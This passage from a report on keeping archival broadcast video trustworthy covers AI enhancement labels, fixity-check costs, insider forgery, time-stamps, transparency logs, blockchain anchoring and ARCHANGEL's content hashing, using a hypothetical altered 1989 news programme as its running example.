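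The broadcast copy can also contain frames that never existed on the film. If a film does not run at 24 frames a second, NFSA changes the rate by blending neighbouring frames or calculating new ones between them. Film shot at 18 frames a second needs at least six extra frames for every second. This is normal practice, but a researcher who examines a single frame needs to know about it.

AI enhancement can add far more. Enlarging the 1989 picture to 1440 × 1080 pixels produces nearly four pixels for every one in the scan, and the software must estimate the added detail. The result may be nicer to watch, but a face the software has sharpened is poor evidence of who was in the room. The untouched scan should remain the master, even though keeping both versions takes more storage.

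The record for the enhanced copy should identify the tool and what it did. FADGI's draft shows how to do this with existing PREMIS fields. For the 1989 programme, the entries might look like this:

| What to record | PREMIS field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | eventType | Image modification |
| Date and time | eventDateTime | 3 June 2026, 14:10 |
| What the AI did | eventDetail | Reduced noise and enlarged the picture to 1440 × 1080 |
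| Software | linkingAgentIdentifier | Name and version of the model |
| Human check | linkingAgentRole | Human reviewer |
| Source file | Linked object with the role "source" | Untouched preservation master |
| New file | Linked object with the role "outcome" | Enhanced access copy |
| Integrity | Object fixity | SHA-256 hash of each file |

The draft also suggests that archives consider recording explicitly that no AI was involved, where that would be meaningful. Otherwise, a blank field could mean either that nobody used AI or that nobody recorded its use.

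Viewers do not see PREMIS records, so the copy itself needs a label. For example, Ava DuVernay's documentary *14th* (2026), about birthright citizenship in the United States, uses AI to make photographs of Black Americans from the decades after slavery appear to move. "We actually animated some photos that are in the public domain," DuVernay told The Hollywood Reporter, in an interview quoted in Token Runner's *Animating the Archive* (2026). She said that the film did not fabricate any person and that viewers had reported feeling closer to the period. Critics objected that the people in the photographs could not consent.

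The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary researchers and producers, warned in 2024 that animating a photograph could imply that a film camera was present when it was not. It advised filmmakers to tell audiences about their use of generative AI. Token Runner could not establish whether *14th* labels the animated shots. Google's animations of photographs from the Harley-Davidson Museum let viewers switch back to the original picture, which is better where the format allows it.

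An animated still from a 1989 newsroom could be mistaken for real footage because there were television cameras in the room, whereas a historian would suspect a moving picture from the 1870s, before film cameras existed. Once a clip like the newsroom one is shown outside the documentary, viewers can tell it from real footage only by a label in the picture or a record that they can find.

Labels can also be too vague. In October 2026 Brendan Keefe, an investigative reporter at the Atlanta station WANF, posted an old picture from his coverage of the Enron scandal. According to the trade site FTVLive's *That Pesky AI Label* (2026), he had apparently used AI to make it look better, and a "Made with AI" tag appeared under the post. He deleted it and posted the blurry original instead. The tag was probably accurate, but it did not show readers whether software had sharpened the picture or invented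 it. An archive can give a fuller description, such as "1989 broadcast, enlarged and sharpened with AI, original available", if it still has the original.

### What checking costs

A fixity check has to read the whole file, so checking takes longer as the collection grows. A ten-petabyte archive holds 10 million gigabytes, enough for 400,000 half-hour programmes at 25 gigabytes each. Reading it all at one gigabyte a second would take about 116 days. Checking three full copies at that speed, one after another, would take 347 days. Checking one copy every month would mean reading nearly four gigabytes a second without a break.

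NFSA keeps a primary copy and two backups of its collection on data tapes, in three locations and on tapes from three manufacturers. At 12 terabytes per tape, each copy of a ten-petabyte collection would fill about 834 tapes. Reading the tapes also wears them. Barsness and colleagues quote an earlier NDSA warning that monthly checks could quickly bring a tape system to the maximum number of reads it is designed for.

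According to the University of Melbourne's *Fixity checking*, the Digital Preservation Coalition's rule of thumb is to check data tapes about once a year and hard drives about every six months. If our ten-petabyte archive were on hard drives, checking a single copy that often would take 231 days of reading a year. That is feasible but leaves little capacity for other work on the same equipment.

Checking only a sample of files takes fewer resources, and nine of 74 institutions in the 2017 survey did this, with samples between 1 and 50 per cent. A sample can reveal a failing storage system, which tends to damage many files, but a 1 per cent sample has only a 1 per cent chance of including a single forged programme. A rolling schedule is better for finding forgeries. If the archive checks a different twelfth of its files each month, it covers every file within a year and reads only about a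 third of a gigabyte a second.

More frequent checks also narrow down when a change happened. If the 1989 master passed on 1 March and failed on 1 September, the archive can concentrate on who had access during those six months. It should also check a master every time someone copies it. That takes less than half a minute for this programme at one gigabyte a second, and it stops an altered master from producing altered access copies.

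### What archives do in practice

Most institutions that answer NDSA's surveys use some form of fixity information. The share was 84 per cent in 2017, over 96 per cent of 116 respondents in NDSA (2021), and 94 per cent of 89 respondents in a 2025 survey (NDSA, 2026). These figures probably overstate how common the practice is, since institutions that care about fixity are more likely to complete a survey about it.

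They also provide little information about television. Nearly half of the 2017 respondents were universities or their libraries and archives. FIAT/IFTA's *2025 Timeline Survey Results* covers media archives, but fixity checks are not among the topics it lists, which are formats, content management, access, metadata and relations with the public.

Fixity checks rarely fail, and the cause is usually accidental. In 2025 a quarter of respondents to NDSA's survey had never encountered a failure, and the most common errors were corrupted data and interrupted network transfers. In 2021 nearly 11 per cent saw failures several times a year. Staff who deal with a broken transfer every few months may assume that the next failure has the same cause.

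Respondents to the 2025 survey typically confirmed that an error was real, looked for the cause and replaced the bad file with a known good copy. Replacing the file is sensible when a disk is damaged, but it could destroy the evidence of a forgery. The archive should set the failed file aside and compare its frame list with the old one before restoring anything. It should also check the replacement against the original hash. Otherwise an insider could alter a backup, damage the master and wait for a colleague to "repair" it with the altered version.

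FADGI's draft suggests deliberately altering a file to test whether the checks detect it. An archive could paint someone out of six seconds of a test programme, then leave the altered file for its normal scheduled checks. This would test whether the software works and whether anyone reads the failure report.

### Before the first hash, and after an insider's

Suppose the station had digitised the 1989 tape in 2009, moved the file between two storage systems, and first hashed it in 2019. Checking against that hash could not reveal edits made to the tape between 1989 and 2009, or to the file between 2009 and 2019.

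Gaps like this are probably common in older collections. In the 2017 survey, 14 of 88 institutions used no fixity information, so they had no hashes for anything digitised by then. An archive can sometimes establish an earlier baseline by finding an old backup, a contractor's delivery list with hashes, or the original tape in playable condition. Otherwise, it should include the baseline date in its claim, as in "unchanged since 4 March 2019", because "verified original" claims more than the archive can show.

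Once the baseline is recorded, the weak point is an insider who can replace the file and every stored copy of its hash and frame list. In 2017, 34 of 74 institutions named system administrators as responsible for fixity checks, more than named any other role, and administrators can usually overwrite stored files too.

The NDSA recommends that no one person have write access to all copies. This makes it harder for a lone insider to alter every copy, but it does not stop several employees who work together or a director who can give them all orders. The archive needs the copy of the hash that it keeps outside the institution to detect changes made by these people.

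## Publishing the hashes so that the archive cannot rewrite them

Suppose the archive hashes its master of the 1989 programme in 2026. In 2030, a system administrator replaces the master with the version without the person and changes the stored hash, the frame list and the event log to match, so every later fixity check passes.

Now suppose a university library received a list of the archive's hashes in 2026. Anyone who compares the library's list with the archive's current one will find that they differ in one line. The archive could still answer that the library had copied the hash wrongly, or had altered it to embarrass the archive. The library's list would be much stronger evidence if nobody, including the library, could have produced it after 2026. There are several ways to achieve this, all of which rely on the archive being able to give hashes to strangers, because they are short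 and do not reveal the footage.

### Time-stamps from an outside authority

A time-stamp authority is a service that signs a statement that a given hash existed at a given time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *RFC 3161*, set out a standard procedure:

1. The archive sends the authority the master's hash, the name of the hashing method and, optionally, a random number.
2. The authority checks that it recognises the method and that the hash has the right length. It must not examine the hash in any other way, and it never receives the video.
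3. It adds the time and a serial number, signs the result with a key that it uses for nothing else, and returns this "token".
4. The archive checks the signature, confirms that the token contains its own hash and random number, and stores the token.

If someone doubts the master in 2035, they can hash the file and compare the result with the token. A match shows that exactly this file existed in 2026. The administrator cannot get an honest authority to issue a 2026 token for a file made in 2030.

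A dishonest timestamping authority, or anyone who stole its signing key, could issue a false timestamp. Adams and colleagues describe the authority as a trusted third party and expect customers to judge its security from the policies it publishes.

The archive's own staff can also get around the system, because a token is useful only to someone who still has it. The administrator could delete the 2026 token and obtain a new one for the altered file, with a valid time-stamp from 2030. An insider who plans ahead could time-stamp both versions in 2026 and later delete the token for the version they want to disown. The tokens do not identify who requested them, so nobody could tell from the remaining token that the other had existed.

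### Linked time-stamps and the newspaper

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, 1991) describes a way to guard against a dishonest time-stamping service. Each certificate includes a hash computed from the one before it. If the 1989 programme is request number 500, its certificate depends on number 499, which depends on number 498, and so on. To insert a false entry before number 500, the service would have to change that certificate and every later one, but its customers already hold them. Each customer also learns who made the next request, so anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the customers before and after for theirs.

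The service could still invent a long false chain with imaginary customers. Printing a hash of the chain makes this much harder. Surety, a company that Haber and Stornetta founded, began publishing a weekly hash in the classified pages of *The New York Times* in 1995. To rewrite an earlier week, a forger would have to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world. The service could still backdate an entry by a few days, before the next hash went to press, but this hardly matters to an archive worried about edits made years later.

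An archive can do something similar by printing one hash of its whole list in an annual report that other libraries collect. This costs almost nothing. But readers can use the printed hash only to check the list, not to reconstruct it, so someone outside the archive also needs to keep a copy of the list.

### A log that anyone can check

A transparency log is a public list to which the operator can add entries, but if the operator removes or changes any, outside observers can prove it. The best-known logs cover the certificates that web browsers use to confirm that they have reached the right site. These logs let a site's real owner watch for certificates that it never requested, though they do not stop anyone from issuing one to an impostor. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how the logs work and notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

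Publishing the hashes in a log closes the gap that time-stamps leave. The administrator can still replace a file, but readers who check the log will reject the new version unless its hash is there too. If the administrator adds it, anyone can see both hashes and their dates.

The log combines its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which each hash is computed from the two below it. Take a log of eight recordings in which the 1989 programme is the third. The log hashes each entry to get H1 to H8, then hashes neighbouring results together until only one hash, the root, remains:

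```
                      root
               /                \
          H1234                  H5678
         /     \                /     \
      H12       H34          H56       H78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4      H5   H6   H7   H8
```

The operator signs the root and publishes it. If anyone changes one of the eight entries, the root changes as well.

An **inclusion proof** shows that an entry is in the log. For the 1989 programme, the operator supplies H4, H12 and H5678. A reader computes H3 from the entry, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines H12 with H34 to get H1234, and combines H1234 with H5678. If the result matches the published root, the entry is in the log. The three supplied hashes let the reader check this without seeing the other seven entries.

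A **consistency proof** shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose a historian saved the root when the log had six entries, which was the hash of H1234 and H56. When the log reaches eight entries, the operator supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The historian hashes the first two together, checks that the result matches the saved root, and then uses all three to compute the new root. If the operator had since altered the 1989 entry, H1234 would be different, and no set of hashes that the operator could find would produce both roots.

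The proofs stay small because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold. Twenty levels can hold 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries, so an inclusion proof in a log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof needs at most one more hash, for a total of 672 bytes. A log of a billion entries would need only ten more hashes per proof.

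The web logs also give a signed receipt for each entry they accept. If the operator later cannot prove that the log contains the entry, the receipt is evidence against the operator. An archive that submits hashes to a log run by someone else should therefore keep its receipts and give copies to an outsider.

### One log for the historian, another for everyone else

Each observer checks these proofs separately, so the proofs cannot rule out that different observers are seeing different logs. Suppose the archive runs its own log and the director orders the 1989 programme changed. The operator could keep showing the historian the log with the genuine hash while showing new visitors a second log, with the hash of the altered programme in third place. Every proof would succeed because each log is consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude that users have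 to treat a log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedies outside their specification.

If the historian and a new visitor compared their signed roots, they would find two different roots for logs of the same length, which proves that the operator cheated. Independent organisations called witnesses make this comparison routine. Each witness stores the latest root it has seen. When the log grows, the operator sends each witness the new root with a consistency proof, and the witness signs the root only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures.

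The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If there are *n* witnesses and readers require *k* signatures, the operator needs *k* signatures on each of two conflicting roots to deceive them. At least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must then have signed both, which an honest witness would never do. With five witnesses, a single dishonest one could be enough if readers require three signatures, but the operator needs three dishonest witnesses if readers require four. However, requiring four signatures means that the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

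A witness stores very little and never needs to see any video, so a small university could do the job. Finding witnesses who are independent of each other is harder. Five departments of the same ministry count as only one witness if the minister can give orders to them all. A better group might include a foreign archive, a newspaper and a university in another country. Haber and Stornetta's second scheme, from 1991, used a related idea. The document's hash determined at random which other customers had to sign, so nobody could choose friends as signers.

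### Anchoring in Bitcoin

A blockchain is a list of records, grouped into blocks, that many computers maintain together. Each block contains a hash of the previous one, much as in Haber and Stornetta's chain. Bitcoin, the oldest, has no central operator. Adding a block to it takes an enormous amount of computation, and anyone changing an old block would have to redo that work for that block and every later one.

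OpenTimestamps is a free system that uses Bitcoin to timestamp files. The archive's software combines the master's hash with a random number and sends the result to a public server. The server collects hashes from many users, builds a Merkle tree from them and puts only the root into a Bitcoin transaction. It then returns the path from the archive's hash to that root. With the file, the path and a copy of Bitcoin's block headers, anyone can check the date without trusting the server. The date may be off by a few hours, because the computers that create the blocks also set their times.

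One transaction can cover any number of files. In 2017 Peter Todd, who created OpenTimestamps, used a single transaction to time-stamp about 750 million files held by the Internet Archive.

Anchoring has the same gap as a time-stamp authority: an insider can anchor two versions and destroy one of the proofs. The archive gets more from it by anchoring the root of its public log, because one small proof then dates every entry up to that point. The methods compare as follows:

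| Method | Who could backdate a hash | Can outsiders see every version recorded? |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamp authority | The authority, or a thief with its key | No |
| Linked time-stamps with a printed hash | The service, but only until the next printing | No |
| Transparency log with witnesses | The operator, with enough dishonest witnesses | Yes |
| OpenTimestamps | Someone able to redo Bitcoin's computation | No |

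### Wrong entries and confidential recordings

Sooner or later, a cataloguer will hash the wrong file or attach a hash to the wrong title. Nobody can delete the mistaken entry, so the archive has to add a correction that refers to it and explains the mistake. The mistaken entry will still pass an inclusion proof, so anyone who looks up a recording also has to check for later entries about it.

An insider could disguise a forgery as a correction or a routine format conversion. The log does not prevent this, but software can alert outsiders whenever a second entry appears for the same programme. It helps if each entry contains hashes of both the file and the frame list, because an entry for a supposedly lossless conversion needs an explanation if the frame-list hash has changed.

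Many archives hold footage that they cannot show, such as police recordings or interviews with people who are still at risk. Nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash, but anyone who already has a copy of the file can hash it, compare the result with the published hash, and find out that the archive holds it too. Publishing the hash of a short text, such as a name, is riskier because someone can hash likely names until one matches.

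The archive can avoid both problems by adding a long, secret random number to the material before hashing it for publication. It can later give the number to a court or a researcher, who can then check the entry. If the law requires the archive to erase a recording, it can destroy the number too, so that nobody can connect the remaining log entry to anything. But an insider could also pretend to lose the number to make a genuine recording impossible to verify, so a notary or another archive should hold a sealed copy.

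Starling Lab's *Mom, I See War* (2024) describes how an archive of war drawings by Ukrainian children combined public and private records. The project registered hashes of 10,026 drawings and their descriptions on a public blockchain. It published the drawings with the children's surnames removed, and put the complete records into encrypted storage with OpenTimestamps certificates. The storage providers committed to keep the encrypted files for only 18 months. After that, the published hashes remain, but someone has to renew the storage.

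### The Shoah Foundation's testimonies

Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford and the University of Southern California (USC), also made the best-known attempt to protect a large video archive with these methods. The archive belongs to the USC Shoah Foundation, which has recorded about 56,000 testimonies from survivors and witnesses of the Holocaust and other mass violence. Fast Company Middle East's *Inside Starling Lab* reports that the collection contains 115,000 hours of video and takes up five petabytes. The first test case was a 130-minute interview from 1998 with Anita Lasker-Wallfisch, who played the cello in the Auschwitz orchestra.

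For each testimony, the team checks that the file has not degraded, then computes a hash that covers the recording and its metadata. It stores the file on Filecoin, a network that pays independent companies in cryptocurrency to keep data. Every 24 hours, each company must complete a calculation that is possible only if it still has all the data it promised to store. Storing the file this way protects against deletion as well as alteration, whereas a lost recording cannot be recovered from a published hash.

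When Fast Company Middle East described the project, in about 2022, four storage providers had a low-resolution copy of the archive, and a high-resolution copy was on its way to 20. Later accounts disagree about how much Filecoin holds:

- Filecoin's *Starling Lab Establishing Trust for Humanity's Data* reports that the team uploaded all of the Foundation's current data, and a case study by Filecoin puts the number at more than 56,000 testimonies.
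- According to Filecoin Foundation's *Flickr Foundation, Internet Archive, and Other Leading Organizations Leverage Filecoin* (2025), a new 22-petabyte storage site at USC initially held "parts of" the archive. Starling Lab's *History Lab* uses the same words.
- Starling Lab's *Distributed Storage* describes the collaboration as permanently preserving 55,000 testimonies.

These statements may be compatible, since other providers could hold what the USC site lacks. But none of the accounts gives a current count of complete, high-resolution copies, or reports that an outsider has retrieved a sample and compared it with the Foundation's masters. The verification they describe is the network's automatic check, which shows that a provider still has the bytes it received. It cannot show that those bytes match what the camera recorded in 1998, so everyone still depends on the Foundation's earlier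 records for that.

Most of these accounts come from organisations with a stake in the project. Filecoin's developer and a related foundation gave Starling Lab a $2 million grant, although Jonathan Dotan, the lab's founding director, said the grant did not oblige the lab to use Filecoin. Dotan has been more cautious than the lab's website. In Internet Archive's *In an Ever-Expanding Library, Using Decentralized Storage to Keep Your Materials Safe*, a webinar for librarians, he said the lab tries to avoid words like "permanence" and described the system as "a backup to the backup". The Foundation treats it that way and keeps other copies on tape and in a commercial cloud.

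### Do archives need a blockchain?

Victoria Lemieux, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, assessed a proposed blockchain land registry in *Trusting Records* (2016). She concluded that the technology could help protect records from alteration in the near term if the systems around it were secure. She also found that it could not make a false record reliable and had several limitations for keeping trustworthy records over the long term. In 2017 she and Manu Sporny added that a ledger can separate a record from the other records of the same activity. A hash of the 1989 programme, for example, is not linked to the running order or the station's log, which a historian would want to see before deciding who was in the studio. Lemieux and Sporny proposed a way to add such links to ledgers.

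Defenders reply that an institution's own assurance is no longer enough. Dotan told the librarians that most archives only store their hashes, which leaves the hashes unprotected. He proposes signing them and also putting them on a ledger. The signature adds little if an insider controls the signing key, but he is right that outside evidence is needed.

However, the archive can get outside evidence without a blockchain. The hashes of a million recordings take up 32 megabytes, about as much as one second of the 1989 programme uncompressed, so dozens of libraries could each keep the entire list. A log with independent witnesses also gives the archive public proofs.

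A private ledger, in which a group of archives runs all the computers, adds even less. Its members can agree to rewrite it, so it protects the hashes about as well as using the same archives as witnesses, but takes more work. Murray and Sternfeld conclude that ARCHANGEL, a British trial of such a ledger, was technically feasible, but that each participating institution needs the staff and equipment to install, maintain and upgrade the system.

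The one real advantage of public blockchains is that an archive does not have to find or persuade any witnesses. This could be decisive in a country where the government controls every plausible witness. Elsewhere, the sensible choice is probably a witnessed log whose root the archive anchors through OpenTimestamps once a day. The anchoring is free, and if Bitcoin ever disappears, the archive still has its witnesses. Paying a network of strangers to store the footage is a separate decision, which should depend on the price and on how many good copies the archive already has.

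### A date does not make footage genuine

A log protects whichever version the archive hashed first. If a person had been edited out of that version, a genuine copy found later on a viewer's tape would look like the forgery. An archive could also log a wholly synthetic programme under the title "Evening news, 1989". The entry would prove only that the file existed by the date it was logged. Neither the time-stamp authority nor the witnesses have watched the recording, so their signatures do not support the title or the broadcast date.

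The publication date of a hash can still rule out some forgeries. If an archive published a master's hash in 2019, nobody can have made that file with VOID or Aleph 2.0, which both date from 2026. A sceptic would have to argue that someone altered it earlier, with the slower and more expensive methods available then. A hash published today likewise protects against tools that do not yet exist, so archives have good reason to hash old collections and publish the hashes now, even where they cannot vouch for what happened to the files before.

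## Checking footage after it has been converted to a new format

Archives eventually convert their files to newer formats. Suppose that in 2035 an archive converts its 400,000 half-hour programmes from FFV1 to a newer format. Every programme gets a new hash and a second entry in the transparency log. If an administrator converts an altered version of the 1989 programme, outsiders cannot use an alert for second entries to detect it, because all 400,000 programmes trigger the alert. The same problem arises whenever the archive makes an access copy, usually with lossy compression that changes almost every pixel slightly.

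Signing the video stream itself helps only slightly. *Trustworthy Authentication Mechanism for Video Coding at an Elementary Stream Level*, by Pfaff, Sühring and colleagues, describes signatures embedded in H.264, H.265 and H.266 video. Each signature covers a segment of the stream and the hash of the previous segment, so nobody can remove, insert or reorder segments unnoticed. Because the signatures cover the compressed data, they should survive if the archive moves the stream unchanged into another type of file, but any re-encoding invalidates them. The archive then has to sign the new version, and an insider with the key can sign an altered one just as easily.

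That leaves the archive three options: keep the old master and compare the pictures, use only reversible conversions, or compute a hash from the content instead of the file.

### Comparing the new copy with the old master

If the archive still has its 2026 master, anyone with access can check that file against the log and then compare it with the new copy. After a lossless conversion, they only need to compare the two files' lists of frame hashes, as BFI does.

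The lists have to describe the frames in the same form, though. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, decoded 12 compressed video files on two types of computer. The frames were identical in YUV, the form in which most video formats store brightness and colour, but differed after the same version of the same software had converted them to RGB, the form that screens use. An archive that hashes RGB frames could therefore get 45,000 false alarms when it replaces its servers.

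A lossy copy never matches the original exactly, so the archive has to measure how much they differ and where. Suppose the missing person was 45 pixels wide and 90 high in a picture of 720 × 576. That is 4,050 of 414,720 pixels, or about 1 per cent. Suppose compression changes the brightness of each pixel by 2 levels on average, on a scale from 0 to 255, while replacing the person with background changes those pixels by 40. The difference in that area is then 20 times what compression would cause, and a map of the differences should show it.

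Kazempourradi and colleagues tested such maps on still images. They altered between 1 and 25 per cent of each picture, compressed, shrank or cropped many of the results, then lined them up with the originals and used the maps to locate the edits. The simplest map, a slightly blurred pixel difference, did best at the setting they used. Its average score was 0.75, where 1 means it marked every altered pixel and no others. It scored 0.93 on replaced text and 0.84 on changed colours. Regions filled in by a neural network were the hardest to locate, at 0.56, because a good fill of a plain background changes few pixels. Removing a visible person should usually change more.

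At that setting the map also flags 1 per cent of the pixels in unedited copies. In the 1989 picture that is about 4,150 pixels, slightly more than the person occupied. But the edited pixels form a single patch that stays in place for up to 150 frames, whereas compression errors tend to scatter and change from frame to frame. Software that compares a whole sequence could use this difference to tell them apart, although the benchmark did not test in-frame edits on video.

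An outsider can also repeat the conversion from the old master with the same software and settings. If the software behaves identically on both computers, the two new files match bit for bit, so nobody has to decide how much difference is acceptable.

All these checks need the old master. Keeping it means storing more data, another ten petabytes for our archive, and maintaining software that can read the old format. An administrator who alters the new copy may also be able to delete the old one, so the archive should count a missing old master as a failed check.

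### Conversions that can be undone

Software can reverse a conversion between lossless formats. If the old file was uncompressed, the software decodes the new one, puts the pixels back in their original order, and adds the header and other data that the archive saved during conversion. The rebuilt file should have the hash that the archive published in 2026. The altered programme would fail this check, because correctly reversing the conversion would not put the missing person back in the picture, and the hash would therefore be different.

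Rebuilding a compressed file, such as one in FFV1, is harder because the archive has to run the same version of the encoder with the same settings. The archive can instead compare the new file's list of picture and sound hashes for each frame with the list from 2026. This requires reading each new file once, and it works even if the old master no longer exists. Rebuilding the file checks everything in it, while the list leaves out time code and captions unless the archive hashes those as well.

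*PP-Mark* (2026), which presents a watermarking system for AI-generated images, takes the same approach to still pictures. It applies SHA-256 to the decoded pixels in a fixed form, so the file type does not affect the hash, but any change to the pixels does. The paper rejects a perceptual hash for this purpose because two different images can share one.

Exact matching limits the conversions an archive can make, because going from 10-bit to 8-bit colour, resizing the picture or changing the frame rate alters every frame hash, even when the change is legitimate. Matching can also fail for old lossy files. The MPEG-2 standard lets decoders round some values differently, so two correct decoders can produce slightly different frames from the same file. The archive should record which decoder it used, or make one lossless decoding and use that as the reference.

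For lossy access copies, cryptographers have proposed using zk-SNARKs, which are short proofs that a computation was carried out correctly. Others can check these proofs without seeing the input, so an archive could show that a public clip came from the master in the log through compression alone, even if the master is confidential. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) reviews three such systems for images: PhotoProof, ZK-IMG and VerITAS. They can cover cropping, scaling, compression and blurring, but according to the paper, their proofs are inefficient in size and checking time. The 1989 programme has 45,000 frames, so the resources needed to prove even one image matter a great deal.

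### ARCHANGEL's content hash

A content hash does not require an exact match. *Deep Learning-based Dual Watermarking for Image Copyright Protection and Authentication* (2025) describes a common method for still pictures. Software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels, separates the result into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and derives 64 bits from the coarse ones. Compression mostly disturbs fine detail, so the hash of a faithful copy should differ from the original's in only a few bits. In a frame of the 1989 programme shrunk this way, each pixel would represent 405 original ones, and the person would occupy about ten pixels.

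*ARCHANGEL* (Bui, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) is the founding experiment for archives. The team, mainly from the University of Surrey, the Open Data Institute and the UK National Archives, ran a trial with the national archives of the UK, Norway and Estonia. They wanted a hash that is unaffected by a change of format but reveals an altered passage, in recordings that can last for hours. One motive was to protect video of Supreme Court hearings, which the UK National Archives holds for five years before releasing it.

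ARCHANGEL hashes a recording in four steps:

1. Software finds the cuts, divides the recording into clips and groups those that look alike. It trains a separate neural network for each group, usually two or three per recording.
2. It takes ten frames a second and divides each clip into blocks of 300 frames, or 30 seconds.
3. A ready-made image-recognition network describes each frame with 1,536 numbers. The network trained for that group then condenses the whole block into 256 numbers. The soundtrack goes through a network of its own, which produces 128.
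4. A last program compresses the results into short binary codes, which become the hash.

To train the networks, the team made 50 transcoded copies of each recording, in various formats and qualities. Each network is trained to reconstruct a block from its short description, predict the next block, and give transcoded copies of a block similar descriptions while giving different blocks distinct ones. A network trained on one recording can become very sensitive to it, and nobody has to decide what a typical archive recording looks like.

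The transcoded copies also set the threshold for each block, which is the largest distance between the description of the original block, *z*, and that of any transcoded copy, *z′*. When someone checks a file later, ARCHANGEL reports tampering if any block is further from the original than its threshold, and it indicates which clip is affected. This assumes that future formats will reproduce the picture at least as faithfully as those used in training. A single very bad copy among the 50 also makes every later check of that block more lenient, which gives some power to whoever prepares the copies.

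The hashes, the thresholds and a SHA-256 hash of each network are stored on a private blockchain that the archives run together, where a majority has to approve new entries. The networks stay in the archive with the video, so an insider can read them, but a replacement network would fail a hash check.

### What the trial measured

Bui and colleagues used 33 recordings. For each one, they made ten untampered copies in H.265, a format not used for the training copies. They made another 100 copies with a passage of one to ten seconds removed, and 100 with one to ten seconds of picture or sound replaced by white noise. Recall is the share of altered copies that the system detected, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

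| Collection | Recordings | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC footage of the 1992 Olympics | 21 | 0.756 | 0.981 |
| YouTube videos of the 2012–2016 Olympics | 5 | 0.823 | 0.944 |
| UK court hearings | 7 | 0.925 | 0.919 |

ARCHANGEL was consistently effective for altered passages of about three seconds or more, and weak for those under two seconds. Sound made a large difference in the court hearings, where the picture hardly changes. The system missed almost a quarter of the altered copies of the 1992 footage, which is the closest match to our 1989 programme. That footage's old format and low picture quality made transcoded copies vary more, which raised the thresholds.

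Training typically took several hours per video on a cluster with four graphics processors in each machine, but computing a hash afterwards took less than a minute. The networks needed 100 to 200 megabytes of storage per clip. The hashes took up about 1,024 bits per minute of video, and the blockchain accepted at most 32 kilobytes per entry, so a recording could be at most 256 minutes long.

These are good results for the faults that worried the team, such as a bulk conversion that cuts off the end of a file or corrupts some frames. But a forger would not use white noise to falsify history, and the trial included no case in which a person was removed from part of the picture while everything else stayed the same. The copies with missing passages also kept their original encoding, so the trial did not combine that kind of edit with a format conversion, as a forger would.

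### Why the threshold lets the 1989 edit through

A much simpler content hash could measure only the average change in brightness over a 30-second block. In this example, light compression changes each pixel by 2 levels and heavy compression by 4. As before, the edit changes 1 per cent of the picture by 40 levels, for six of the 30 seconds. White noise changes the picture by about 70 levels.

| Copy | Average change over the block |
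|---|---|
| Honest, light compression | 2.00 |
| Person removed, light compression | 2.08 |
| Honest, heavy compression | 4.00 |
| Six seconds of noise, otherwise light compression | 15.60 |

The edit affects a hundredth of the picture for a fifth of the time, so it adds only 0.01 × 0.2 × 38 = 0.08. (The factor is 38 rather than 40 because the patch would have changed by 2 levels anyway.) A threshold of 4 accepts both honest copies and rejects the noise, but it also accepts the copy without the person. A threshold below 2.08 would reject that copy, but it would also reject the heavily compressed honest copy.

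ARCHANGEL's networks compare learned features, so the real numbers would differ. A network first trained to recognise objects might produce a very different description if someone in the foreground vanished, but it works from pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, in which the person in our example measures about 19 by 47. Only a test could show how often it would detect the removal. However, any system that sets its threshold from the largest change in description caused by a legitimate copy will accept every edit that causes a smaller change.

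Kazempourradi and colleagues measured this effect on still images with SSCD, a neural network that finds copies of pictures. When an edit covered a quarter of the image, SSCD accepted the result as a match in 33 per cent of cases. When the edit covered 1 per cent, about as much as our missing person, it accepted 99 per cent. A fingerprint this tolerant is "by design, not a tamper detector", according to the benchmark. SSCD's users want to find the original even if someone has changed a detail.

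### The 2020 version

Bui, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Tamper-proofing Video with Hierarchical Attention Autoencoder Hashing on Blockchain*, replaced the network with one that summarises short stretches of a block and then combines the summaries. Each recording needs only two networks, one for picture and one for sound, which together take up about 50 megabytes. On the same three collections, recall rose to between 0.973 and 1.00, and the system worked consistently from about two seconds.

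The new training material included blocks with up to 5 per cent of their frames removed or replaced by noise, the same kinds of damage as in the tests. These examples account for the smaller part of the improvement. In a smaller comparison on 12 recordings, the earlier network caught 89.8 per cent of removed passages, while the new one caught 96.0 per cent when trained without the examples and 98.8 per cent when trained with them. The new design is clearly better at finding gross damage, but the tests still contained no edits to part of a frame. For recordings longer than 15 minutes, the blocks grew to 60 seconds, so the six-second edit would make up only a tenth of a block.

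The tests had 20 altered copies for every honest one, so precision could be at least 0.996 even with some false alarms. The published figures imply nine false alarms among 330 honest copies: none for the 1992 footage, four among 50 copies of the newer Olympic videos, and five among 70 copies of court hearings. At that overall rate of 2.7 per cent, converting 400,000 programmes honestly would produce about 11,000 false alarms, and archivists would have to find the one forged programme among them, if the system caught it.

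Training took two hours for a three-minute video and 27.5 hours for a 90-minute one, which suggests about ten hours for the 1989 programme. At that rate, 400,000 programmes would take one machine more than 450 years. Newer equipment should be faster, and the team attributed most of the time to decoding and reading the frames. Even so, training would become practical for a few thousand important recordings long before it was practical for an entire archive.

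The national archives of the United States and Australia joined the trial, which brought the number to five. The university deliberately ran eight of the 15 computers on the blockchain, a majority, so that it could add members without asking the others. Bui and colleagues say that a real system would give every party the same number of computers. But during the trial the university alone could have approved changes to past records, so the trial did not show in practice that independent archives can prevent each other from altering records.

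### Deliberate attacks and newer methods

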